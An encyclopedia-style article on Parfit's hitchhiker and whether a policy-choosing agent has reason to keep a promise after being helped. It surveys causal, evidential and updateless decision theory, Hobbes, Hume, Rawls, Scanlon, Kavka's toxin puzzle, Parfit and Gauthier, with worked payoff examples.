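# Whether an agent that chooses policies in advance has reason to keep a promise after it has been paid

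## The problem of paying for help already given

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. A person receives help because they promised to pay for it, and must decide whether to pay after they have already been helped. The thought experiment is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used a similar case in the 1980s to ask whether a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts.

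*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a traveller who is dying in the desert. A driver offers him a ride into the city on condition that he withdraws $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and gives it to her. She has no way to enforce this, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and will leave him in the desert if she thinks he will not pay. Dying there would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. If he reaches the city, should he pay?

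The dollar figures represent how much each outcome matters to the traveller overall, not just the cash involved. This stipulation is important later in the argument.

The case is hard because the traveller can pay only when he no longer needs the ride. LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki page that quotes an earlier version with a fare of only $100, describes the case as a sacrifice that comes after the benefit. If the traveller had $1,000 in his pocket and the driver wanted it up front, there would be no puzzle. Paying would get him out of the desert, so it would be foolish to refuse.

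### Working backwards

The hitchhiker case can be reduced to a game with two moves, without the desert or the lie detector. First, the truster (the driver) chooses whether to help. If she helps, the promiser (the traveller) chooses whether to repay.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify the driver's payoffs in their statement of the case, so suppose the trip costs her $100 in fuel and time. There are three possible outcomes.

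| What happens | Traveller | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves him in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes him to town and he pays | −$1,000 | +$900 |
| She takes him to town and he refuses | $0 | −$100 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last decision. In town, the traveller loses $1,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, so he refuses if he considers only what is still to come. A driver who foresees this expects to lose $100 if she helps and nothing if she drives on, so she drives on. The traveller dies and the driver earns nothing, although both prefer the middle row of the table to the top one.

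The same reasoning applies when the stakes are small and nobody is in danger. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, describes a laboratory version in which two players have $5 each. The first player can keep his money, and both go home with $5. Or he can pass it to the second player, and the experimenter triples it, which brings her total to $20. She can then keep it all, or give him $7.50 and keep $12.50. If she cares only about her own payoff, she keeps it all. A first player who expects this doesn't pass the money, so the two go home with $10 between them instead of $20.

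Economists call a close relative of this problem the trust game, which David Kreps published in 1990. Arce, in *Taking corporate culture seriously*, observes that in its only subgame perfect equilibrium (a pair of plans, each of which is best for its player from every point of the game onward), the players miss out on the gains from mutual trust. He adds that this conflicts with intuition and with how people play the game in experiments. The experiments don't settle the question here, because people who share the money may like sharing or dislike letting down someone who trusted them, in which case the dollar amounts don't accurately measure what they want.

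The backward argument assumes that the promiser will decide afresh once he has the help, and that the truster can tell that he will. If the truster can't always tell, some promisers will get help and then not pay. A traveller who had never thought about what he would do in town might sincerely believe that he would pay, say so, get his ride and then change his mind. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume agents clever enough to know in the desert how they will reason in the city. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the driver may also ask the traveller whether he has really thought it through, and whether he is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will probably think another in town, and she watches his face as he answers. The traveller's problem is that he can accurately predict his own conduct and can't hide the prediction, rather than that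 he lacks good intentions at the roadside.

Arbital points out that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided that the traveller's chance of survival shifts by an amount worth more than $1,000 to him. With $1,000,000 at stake, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1,000. Arbital also notes that the driver acts for understandable reasons. She wants her petrol money, whereas many puzzles in this literature require a mysterious being who predicts people and hands out fortunes accordingly.

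### Why the two standard theories refuse

Most philosophical work on the question starts from two theories of rational choice, both of which evaluate acts given what the agent now knows. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that causes the best expected outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act whose performance would be the best news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness.

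The act that causes the best outcome is usually also the one that would be the best news. The two differ when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, smoking does no harm, but a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An agent who enjoys smoking abstains under EDT, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Under CDT the agent smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

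CDT and EDT both recommend that the hitchhiker refuse to pay once he is in town. Under CDT, the reason is that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Under EDT, paying would be good news for a traveller who did not yet know whether he had been rescued, because travellers who pay are mostly ones whom drivers rescue. But the traveller in town already knows he is out of the desert. The probability of that is 1 whether or not he pays, so he learns from paying only that he is $1,000 poorer. Both theories therefore value paying at −$1,000 and refusing at $0.

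An agent who follows either theory will also predictably refuse to pay. He can work this out in the desert, so he cannot honestly say that he will pay, and 99 times in 100 he stays there.

### Deciding afresh and choosing in advance

The traveller has the same preferences when he refuses to pay in town as when he wishes in the desert to be someone who pays. He still values his life, and he has learned nothing surprising, since he always knew that he would make this decision in town if he made it at all. He is now comparing the options from a different point in time. Before he receives help (ex ante), the choice is roughly between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, but afterwards (ex post) it is between losing $1,000 and losing nothing.

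CDT and EDT, as just described, are both forms of act choice, in which the agent decides afresh at each moment and treats everything it has already observed as settled. An agent can instead choose a policy in advance. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions, so it fixes what the agent will do in each situation it might observe. If the hitchhiker sees that he is still in the desert and the driver has gone, he has nothing to decide. If he sees that he is in town, he can pay or refuse. He therefore has two policies to choose between, "pay if in town" and "refuse if in town", and whether he gets to town depends on which one the driver guesses he has.

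Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it held before observing anything, then does what that policy prescribes for the situation it observes. According to Arbital, the calculation that assigns "pay" to the observation "I am in the city" does not change when the agent makes that observation, so the traveller still pays on arrival.

This differs from binding, which removes an agent's later choice so that the promised act will happen whatever the agent then prefers. Suppose the traveller could sign an irrevocable order in the desert that moves $1,000 to the driver's account when the car passes the city limits. An agent who follows CDT would sign at once, because signing causes the rescue. If the driver never errs, the agent should be willing to pay up to $999,000 to be able to sign, which is the difference in value between dying and getting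 home $1,000 short. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, finds this odd, because one would expect a rational agent only to gain from having more options, since it can ignore the bad ones, yet this agent would pay to have fewer.

Few dispute that a binding commitment is worth paying for when one is available. The disagreement is about the traveller who had no way to bind himself and can still walk away from the cash machine without paying. *Functional Decision Theory* and UDT both recommend that he pay anyway. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the idea through a similar puzzle, in which an agent has made no commitment, realises that it would have liked to make one, and decides to act as if it had. Such an agent can still refuse, so it needs a reason to pay, which a binding commitment would have made unnecessary.

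A defender of act choice can accept nearly everything said so far about the advantages of being a payer. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this position for another puzzle about prediction, where a causal decision theorist may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act it leads to is irrational. On this view, the traveller in the desert would have done well to make himself a payer, but if he reaches town still free to refuse, he does best to refuse. So the non-payer's misery in the desert doesn't by itself show that there is a reason to pay in town.

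### What would make the case easy

Real travellers usually have ordinary reasons to pay, such as the risk that the driver will sue. If refusing carries an even chance of a court order for $2,500, it costs $1,250 on average, so any theory that weighs expected costs recommends paying $1,000 instead. In Arbital's version, the driver says she doesn't want the bother of small claims court, which removes the threat of a lawsuit.

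Reputation and repeated dealings work in the same way. A traveller who crosses this desert every month, and who expects drivers to talk to each other, loses future rides by refusing to pay. Topper points out that game theorists have long explained cooperation by saying that an agent gives up a gain in this round because others will treat it better in later ones. He likens the driver's reading of the traveller's face to a reputation that operates inside a single encounter. The comparison is helpful, but CDT treats the two cases differently, because paying today may cause the next driver to trust the traveller but can't cause today's driver to have trusted him this morning. The puzzle therefore stipulates that the traveller and driver will never meet again and that nobody else will hear what happened.

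The last easy answer is that the traveller has reason to pay because he may be grateful to the driver and want her to have the money, or might feel wretched about breaking his word. The dollar figures are stipulated to include gratitude, guilt and whatever else he cares about, and they still leave him $1,000 worse off if he pays than if he refuses. If breaking his word felt as bad to him as losing $1,500, CDT would recommend paying, but that would be a different case, with different numbers in the bottom two rows of the table.

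All these answers give the promiser something to gain after the help has arrived. They are good answers to the practical question of how to get people to keep agreements, but they don't address the case in which the promiser has nothing more to gain.

### Two questions about repaying

"Should he pay?" combines a moral question with an instrumental one. The moral question is whether the traveller owes the driver the money, given that he gave his word, she relied on it, and she saved his life. The instrumental question is whether paying serves the traveller's own aims, whatever they are.

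Whether someone owes money for help he has already received is a separate question from whether he gains by paying it. Many people will be certain that he owes the money without thinking that this shows how he gains by paying. A burglar may gain by keeping his promise to split the loot, and we can accept this without believing that his partner has a moral claim to half of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people's moral reaction to the story affects their judgement about whether paying serves the traveller's aims. They compare it with a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a transparent box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The agent sees that the first box is full and must decide whether to leave the $1,000. They argue that this is the same decision the hitchhiker faces, since the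 agent has already received the benefit and is choosing whether to give up $1,000. Yet the common view is that one should take both boxes, while many people want to pay the driver. The box puzzle involves no promise and no rescuer to betray. They also mention a rival explanation, that dying in the desert is a more striking image than money in a box. On either explanation, the intuition that one should obviously pay the driver is weak evidence about what serves the traveller's aims.

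The dispute between act choice and policy choice is mainly about the instrumental question, so writers on the case often make the traveller selfish. Arbital concedes that its readers would keep the promise out of honesty, then asks whether they would survive as ideal selfish agents. But the problem does not depend on selfishness. Suppose the traveller is a saint who would rather give the $1,000 to a children's hospital than to a driver who is comfortably off. Once he is in town, the hospital gets more if he breaks his promise. He therefore has the same problem as the selfish traveller, and a driver who can read his face has the same reason to leave him behind.

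### The suspicion about sunk costs

A sunk cost is one that has been paid and cannot be recovered. Economists teach that such costs should not influence decisions. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive loses the evening without getting the money back. Steele (1996), who defends this doctrine against the philosopher Robert Nozick, derives it from the idea that the cost of an action is whatever one gives up by taking it. On this view, the only costs to weigh are those one can still avoid, and these lie in the future. The bygones principle is the wider rule that only consequences still to come should count in a decision.

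Repaying the driver looks like a breach of the principle that one should ignore sunk costs. The traveller has received a benefit rather than incurred a cost, but the principle covers both. Refusing to pay can't undo the rescue, just as staying to the end of a film can't recover the ticket money. If the traveller pays because of what the driver did for him, he seems to be spending $1,000 because of something his spending can't affect. A policy chooser who wants to resist the comparison has to explain what the payment is for, given that the traveller is already in town.

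## Hobbes, Hume and Rawls on the one who performs second

Thomas Hobbes considered almost the same challenge in 1651, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (available in modern spelling from Standard Ebooks). He holds that people must perform their covenants, agreements that leave at least one side to do its part later. He then imagines an objector, the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that because everyone is in charge of his own survival and contentment, it can't be against reason for him to break a covenant when doing so benefits him.

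The Foole agrees that people make covenants and sometimes break them, and that breaking them is called "injustice". He asks why injustice should be unreasonable for someone who seeks his own good and doesn't fear God, particularly if the prize is large enough to put him beyond the reach of other people's blame and power, as when he seizes a kingdom.

Hobbes's reply to the Foole covers only cases where the other party has already performed or where some power can compel performance. He says that a person in such a case benefits by performing. The traveller in town is in this position, because the driver has done her part. If neither party has performed and no government can enforce the agreement, Hobbes thinks there is no valid covenant to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes his remark that whoever performs first in those conditions merely betrays himself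 to his enemy.

### What the covenant-breaker risks

Hobbes first replies that an act which foreseeably tends to a man's own destruction is unreasonable, even if an unexpected accident turns it to his advantage. He then argues that breaking a covenant is such an act. Where there is no common power to keep the peace, nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. By breaking his covenant, a man declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others will take him into their society, or let him stay, only if they misjudge him, and he can't reasonably count on that.

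Scholars disagree about how this reply works. *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* defends Hobbes's conclusion but rejects the reconstructions by the prominent interpreters Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton. On the simplest reading, the promiser has reason to pay because other people may find out about a breach and shut him out. Suppose exclusion would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Refusing to pay saves him $1,000, so it is a bad risk if the chance of exclusion is more than one in a thousand. Most breaches among neighbours would carry a higher risk than that. But this is the ordinary concern for reputation, and the hitchhiker case stipulates that nobody will hear of the breach. Hobbes could fairly answer that real people are never certain of that.

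Kavka offers a different reading, which the University of Michigan lecture notes *Philosophy 433* call rule-egoist. When the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, a self-interested person may do better to follow a rule of keeping every covenant, except when that threatens his life, than to judge each one separately. The notes compare the covenant-breaker to someone who plays Russian roulette for prizes, using a gun with a very large number of chambers. He will probably win the next prize, but he risks his life each time he plays.

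In an invented example, a man breaks ten covenants because each breach looks safe. Nine of them gain him $1,000 each, and the tenth gets him cast out, which costs him $1,000,000. He ends up $991,000 worse off, so breaking covenants whenever it looked safe was a bad bet. But if he knows how often his judgement fails, he can allow for it each time. Each breach then has an expected value of −$99,100, so he keeps each covenant without needing a rule. Kavka's rule is useful for people who can't correct their own overconfidence, which may well be most of us, but it gives a traveller who really does know he is safe no reason to keep his promise.

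Hobbes's text also suggests that a covenant-breaker can lose out before he breaks any covenant, because people who understand how he thinks won't join him. The driver, for example, refuses a ride to someone who she thinks won't pay. David Gauthier rebuilt the reply to the Foole on this basis in the 1980s. On this account, being disposed not to pay is a very bad bet. But the traveller makes that bet in the desert, and by the time he reaches town he has won it. Hobbes's point about luck shows that the traveller was unwise to rely on the driver's making a mistake, but not that he would gain anything by paying her after she has made it, and the Foole can admit that the traveller was lucky.

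Later in the same chapter, Hobbes describes a promiser whom the driver would prefer. He distinguishes just acts from a just man. Someone who keeps covenants only out of fear does just acts but isn't a just man, because he is guided by the apparent benefit of what he is about to do. A just man scorns to owe his contentment to fraud or a broken promise. Hobbes calls this attitude a nobleness of courage and says it is rare, which suggests he didn't expect calculations of self-interest to produce it often.

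Hampton found a further difficulty for Hobbes, which a handout from Pomona College explains with a trade between Alice, who has a horse, and Bill, who has a cow. If it is rational for Bill to hand over the cow once he has the horse, then Alice, knowing that he is rational, can safely hand over the horse first. People could then complete their bargains without a government, and the state of nature would be fairly peaceful, whereas Hobbes thinks it is a state of war. A defender of policy choice would welcome this conclusion, because a truster can safely help a promiser if she knows he has a reason to perform second.

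### Hume's two farmers

David Hume described the same problem among farmers in "Of the obligation of promises", section 5 of the part on justice in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40; Hume Texts Online). One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither has any affection for the other, and both know it. The farmer with the later crop won't help today because he can't count on his neighbour's gratitude tomorrow. So each works alone, and both lose their harvests.

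Hume gives no figures, so suppose that a day's help saves $500 of corn and costs the helper $100 in labour. If both farmers help, each gains $400. But a farmer who has already been helped has gained $500, and returning the help would reduce this to $400, so he won't return it if he considers only this harvest.

Hume thinks moralists can't solve this by making people less selfish, but they can show people a better way to satisfy their selfish passions. People have therefore invented a form of words, the promise, for dealings between those who aren't friends. Hume finds no act of the mind that could create an obligation by itself. Resolving to do something obliges nobody, and a person can promise to do what he has no wish to do. The words add a penalty, because the speaker agrees that nobody need trust him again if he fails to perform. A farmer who has had his neighbour's help then returns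 it because he foresees the consequences of refusing.

Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, calculates how many covenants the promiser must expect for this argument to work. He reads both Hobbes and Hume as assuming that people perform with those who have never cheated and refuse to perform with those who have. Let each covenant that both sides keep be worth 1 to the promiser, and let *g* be the extra he gains by cheating once. If he expects *m* covenants, counting the present one, he gets *m* by keeping them all. If he cheats now, he gets 1 + *g* and nothing afterwards. Keeping his word is therefore better when *m* > 1 + *g*. For the farmers, a covenant that both keep is worth $400 and cheating gains an extra $100, so *g* is 0.25. The promiser does better to return the help if he thinks the chance of one further harvest together is greater than one in four.

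That is an easy condition to meet, but the calculation also depends on how other people behave. If the neighbours go on helping a known cheat, he does best to cheat every time. If hardly anyone keeps covenants anyway, he loses little by breaking one. Vanderschraaf also discusses an argument from Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms about dealings that have a known limit. Suppose both farmers know that they will farm side by side for exactly ten seasons. In the tenth season the promiser has no future trade to protect, so he won't return any help, and his neighbour, who foresees this, won't offer any. A refusal in the ninth season therefore puts nothing at risk either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. The argument works even if the limit is a million dealings, provided that everyone knows the limit, knows that the others are rational, knows that the others know these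 things, and so on. Real farmers rarely know all this, so they may go on cooperating.

The argument for cheating in a last exchange needs none of these assumptions about what everyone knows. Suppose the promiser has sold his farm and leaves the valley tonight, and nobody saw his neighbour help him. He expects no covenants after this one, so *m* is 1 and any gain from cheating makes cheating better. Vanderschraaf considers a Foole with a magic ring that hides his identity whenever he cheats, and suggests two reasons why even he might behave. The ring might stop working one day, or people might suffer so many anonymous breaches that they stop making covenants with anyone. Both reasons depend on future losses, which don't threaten a man who cheats once and then leaves.

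Hume also thinks that promises carry a moral obligation. In his account, people first keep promises out of interest, and a moral sentiment in favour of keeping them develops later, with help from education and politicians. In one of his examples, which is very close to the hitchhiker case, a dangerously wounded man promises a surgeon a fair sum for curing him. Hume says the man would certainly be bound to pay. He adds that the case isn't very different from a promise to a robber, which doesn't bind, and that only public interest can explain why we judge the two so differently. If the wounded man shares the moral sentiment, he has a motive to pay, but in the traveller's case the dollar figures already include such feelings. If the wounded man doesn't share it and will never need a surgeon again, Hume has given him no interest in paying.

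Hume's *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (Hume Texts Online) describes a "sensible knave" who follows honesty as a general rule but takes advantage of all the exceptions. Hume answers that a man whose heart doesn't rebel against such a maxim has lost a considerable motive to virtue. This is surely true of the knave, but it doesn't identify a mistake in his calculation.

### Rawls on practices and the acts within them

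John Rawls discussed promises in response to an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that conduct should be judged by how much good it does overall. Critics said that a utilitarian would break a promise whenever breaking it did slightly more good. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) replied that justifying a practice is different from justifying an act within it. In his example, a father tells his son that a certain man is in jail because he robbed a bank, and that people put each other in jail at all to protect the public. A judge looks back to what the man did, while a legislator looks ahead to the effects of having such laws. Rawls associates the utilitarian view of punishment with the bygones principle, and he proposes that this reasoning suits the legislator's question and not the judge's.

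Rawls applies the same distinction to promises. Promising lets people settle the future and coordinate their plans, and they would lose this great benefit if a promiser could excuse himself by saying that breaking his word was best on the whole. Someone who promises therefore gives up the right to decide on utilitarian or prudential grounds whether to keep his word. He may still plead a recognised excuse, such as that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. Rawls compares a promiser who reopens the general calculation to a batter in baseball who asks for four strikes instead of three because he thinks it would be best on this occasion. Everyone would assume the batter was joking, since he can't treat the rules as advice when they define what he is doing.

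W. D. Ross objected to utilitarian accounts of promising by describing a promise that nobody else knows about. In Rawls's version, a son promises his dying father something about how the estate will be handled. The son can break his promise without damaging the practice of promising or his own reputation, yet he seems just as bound as if others knew. Rawls answers in a footnote that if the son asked, as a reformer might, whether the practice should include an exception for secret promises, he would decide against it. People often want to ask for or give such promises, and the exception would prevent them from doing so.

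Rawls's view comes close to policy choice. If a practice excused promisers who had already received help and would not be caught breaking their word, a driver who expected the traveller to use this excuse would leave him behind. Both would then do worse than under a practice that had no such excuse and that travellers followed. A reformer would therefore reject the excuse. He compares whole rules by their consequences, and the promiser then follows the better rule without comparing again. But Rawls's reformer chooses a public rule for the good of everyone who lives under it, whereas a policy chooser decides what he himself will do, for his own aims, and needs no shared practice.

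Someone may accept all this and still ask why he should stay within the practice. The Foole resembles a fielder who picks the ball off the grass and swears that he caught it. Unlike the batter who wants four strikes, this fielder understands the game. The Foole agrees that he promised, that people will call his act a breach, and that everyone gains from the practice. He also sees that the practice will survive his secret breach and that he will be $1,000 richer. Rawls accepts that citing the rules is useless when someone asks whether he is justified in accepting the practice at all. Rawls was defending utilitarianism against its critics, not trying to prove that the selfish promiser gains by keeping his word.

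He later gave a reason for staying within the practice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains a principle of fairness, under which people must do their part in a just institution if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. A traveller who promises to pay for a lift and then refuses is free-riding on everyone who keeps their promises. This reason to pay applies as much in town as in the desert. But it is a moral reason, so it doesn't answer the Foole, who asked what he would gain.

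### Scanlon on assurance

T. M. Scanlon objected that accounts like this one misidentify the victim. If the traveller's fault is exploiting the practice of promising, he wrongs everyone who supports it, but it seems obvious that he mainly wrongs the driver. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) contrasts practice accounts with the view that a promise-breaker directly wrongs the person whose expectations he disappoints. Roughly, under his own principle, if you deliberately lead someone to expect you to do something, knowing that she wants to be sure of it, and you both understand this, you must do it unless she releases you or you have a special justification. The traveller gave the driver this kind of assurance, so he owes her the $1,000 whether or not their society has a practice of promising.

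Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in 2003 that Scanlon's view is circular. The driver's natural reason for trusting the traveller is that his promise obliges him to pay, but on Scanlon's view he has no obligation until she trusts him. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) defends Scanlon against this charge. But Encarnacion also argues that the theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises, and modifies it to avoid this problem.

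If any account of this kind is right, the traveller has a moral reason to pay that doesn't depend on choosing policies in advance. Even if he decides afresh in town, treating the rescue as settled, he can see that breaking his past assurance would wrong the driver now. An agent who follows CDT and cares about not wronging people can count this against refusing. Someone who thinks duties limit how we may pursue our aims can say that the traveller must pay, whatever the figures are.

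The moral reason also doesn't support policy choice, because either can apply without the other. Suppose a kind driver takes every stranded traveller to town, whether or not she expects him to pay, but asks him to promise her $1,000 and believes him when he does. On Scanlon's view he owes her the money. But if he is selfish, refusing is the better policy by $1,000, because he gets the ride either way. In the case of the predictor and the transparent boxes, the agent has given nobody any assurance and owes nobody anything, yet UDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind. An argument that paying serves the traveller's own aims therefore can't rest on his debt to the driver.

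## The 1980s: whether a rational disposition makes the later act rational

The traveller in the desert would do well to be someone who will pay, but he may find it hard to form the intention to pay. People usually form intentions without effort, yet *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which forming one is surprisingly hard.

### A million dollars for an intention

A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she has every reason to trust, will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her bank account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

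Suppose a day of this illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000. If she intends to drink and then drinks, she is $999,000 better off. If she intends to drink and then doesn't, she is $1,000,000 better off. Without the intention she gets nothing, and is $1,000 worse off if she drinks anyway.

Her first thought is to intend tonight to drink the toxin, then change her mind in the morning. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend. So she tries to give herself a reason to drink. She could sign an agreement that hands all her assets to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Either would work, but the billionaire's contract forbids such incentives, along with hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she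 will drink it.

Kavka attributes her difficulty to the nature of intentions. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. If it were instead a command that a person gives herself, she could give the command at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She can't intend something merely because intending it would be profitable, and the same is true of believing something. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, used a mathematical model to find her best course of action and concluded that this action is irrational.

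The puzzle separates the intention from the act because the billionaire pays her for what she intends at midnight, whatever she does afterwards. Suppose instead that he paid her if he predicted that she would drink, and that his predictions were never wrong. Nobody who left the toxin would then have the money, so she would be choosing between nothing and a net $999,000, after deducting the day's illness. In Kavka's version, even if the scanner is faultless, she can get the money and avoid the illness if at midnight she sincerely intends to drink and at noon she changes her mind. Kavka also removes any evidence that drinking correlates with winning. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds either that nobody has had the offer before or that past winners drank less often than past losers.

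An agent that chooses policies would treat the two versions differently. If the billionaire predicts the act, drinking is the better policy by $999,000. If he scans for the intention, the best policy would be to intend to drink and then not drink, supposing that anyone could do this. In that case, drinking is worthwhile only if the agent has no other way to have the intention.

The hitchhiker case resembles both versions. In the desert, the driver can see only the traveller's present state of mind, as the scanner does, but she looks at it to find out whether he will pay. If he sincerely intends to pay and changes his mind in town, she has made a mistake. The billionaire who pays a woman for her intention, by contrast, has got what he asked for even if she later changes her mind.

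### Parfit on rational irrationality

In Parfit's version of the hitchhiker case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he is the stranded traveller. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he won't pay the promised reward once he is home. The driver can tell, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

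Parfit considers the objection that he could decide to keep his promise, since deciding to would be better for him. His answer, which is close to Kavka's, is that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can decide to pay, he must already believe that he will stop being someone who never acts against his own interests.

He uses the case to examine the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's ultimate rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. The theory implies that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Yet someone who never does this is worse off than someone who keeps his promises even when he believes that doing so will be worse for him. One might conclude that the theory fails on its own terms.

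Parfit denies this because the Self-interest Theory applies to a person's motives as well as his acts. If the traveller can make himself trustworthy, doing so is best for him, so under the theory it would be irrational not to. The theory therefore doesn't recommend the disposition that leaves him stranded. Sauchelli explains in *Introduction to the Collection* that the theory does not imply that a person should never act irrationally.

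But Parfit concludes that the trustworthy traveller acts irrationally when he pays, because paying is a loss that brings him nothing, even though it was rational for him to become a man who would pay. Parfit calls such cases rational irrationality.

He takes one example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children in five minutes, and the police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family so that they can't describe his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he means it. But the man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows it. He reels about the room and tells the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When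 the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. No threat can now make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive can't be irrational.

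Parfit's example of Kate involves no drug, so it avoids the possible objection that a drugged man isn't really choosing. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that her life goes well only so far as she is happy, so she thinks this overwork is worse for her. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be less happy on the whole. She could work less hard and freely chooses not to. Her own theory implies that these choices are irrational, but she thinks they are worth accepting for the sake of a motive that is good for her overall.

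It follows that some people will act irrationally whatever they do. The man with the safe would be irrational to refuse the drug and is irrational once he has taken it. Similarly, if the traveller can make himself trustworthy and doesn't, he has failed to do what is best for him, and if he does, he will later pay $1,000 for no further benefit. Parfit thinks this is no objection to the Self-interest Theory, but the philosopher Joseph Mintoff disagrees. Calling an act irrational is at least uncomfortable when the agent foresaw it, welcomed the prospect, and has made no mistake since.

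### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, the acts that express it are rational too. He hoped this would show that people have reason to act morally even when doing so is worse for them.

He distinguished two kinds of agent, which Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, describes in detail. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement if and only if keeping it has the best expected value for him. A constrained maximiser is disposed to keep fair agreements for their own sake, but she does so only if, given how likely the others are to cooperate, she expects to do better by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated. She is therefore hard to exploit, since she won't keep her side with someone she expects to cheat.

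Gauthier set out his argument using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate, without being able to affect the other's choice. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to neither cooperating. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other will cooperate, so they end up better off than two straightforward maximisers, who won't.

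A straightforward maximiser would do better still if he could pass for a constrained one, because he could then accept other people's cooperation and give nothing in return. Gauthier replied that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not infallibly. Whether constraint is worth having then depends on how accurately people judge each other's dispositions, which is an empirical matter.

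### When constraint is the better disposition

Gauthier expressed this as a condition. Let exploiting someone who cooperates be worth 1, being exploited 0, cooperating together *u*″, and not cooperating *u*′, where 0 < *u*′ < *u*″ < 1. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers.

When two constrained maximisers meet, *p* is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, *q* is the chance that she wrongly expects him to cooperate and he correctly expects her to, in which case he exploits her. In all other encounters neither cooperates, and each gets *u*′. The expected payoffs are as follows.

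| Agent | On meeting a constrained maximiser | On meeting a straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | *u*′ + *p*(*u*″ − *u*′) | *u*′ − *qu*′ |
| Straightforward maximiser | *u*′ + *q*(1 − *u*′) | *u*′ |

An agent meets a constrained maximiser with chance *r* and a straightforward one with chance 1 − *r*. Overall, a constrained maximiser can therefore expect *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′, and a straightforward maximiser can expect *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′). Constraint is the better disposition when

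*rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) > *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

Suppose that *u*′ is 1/3, *u*″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers. The fraction (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) is then 2 and the other fraction is 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3. A constrained maximiser must be more than three times as likely to cooperate when she meets another constrained maximiser as to be exploited when she meets a straightforward maximiser. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, she averages 0.43 and the straightforward maximiser averages 0.40. But if people are worse at reading each other, so that *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, she averages 0.38 and he averages 0.43.

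The threshold also depends on how many people are constrained maximisers. With the same payoffs, it is about 2.1 if nine in ten people are, and 11 if only one in ten is.

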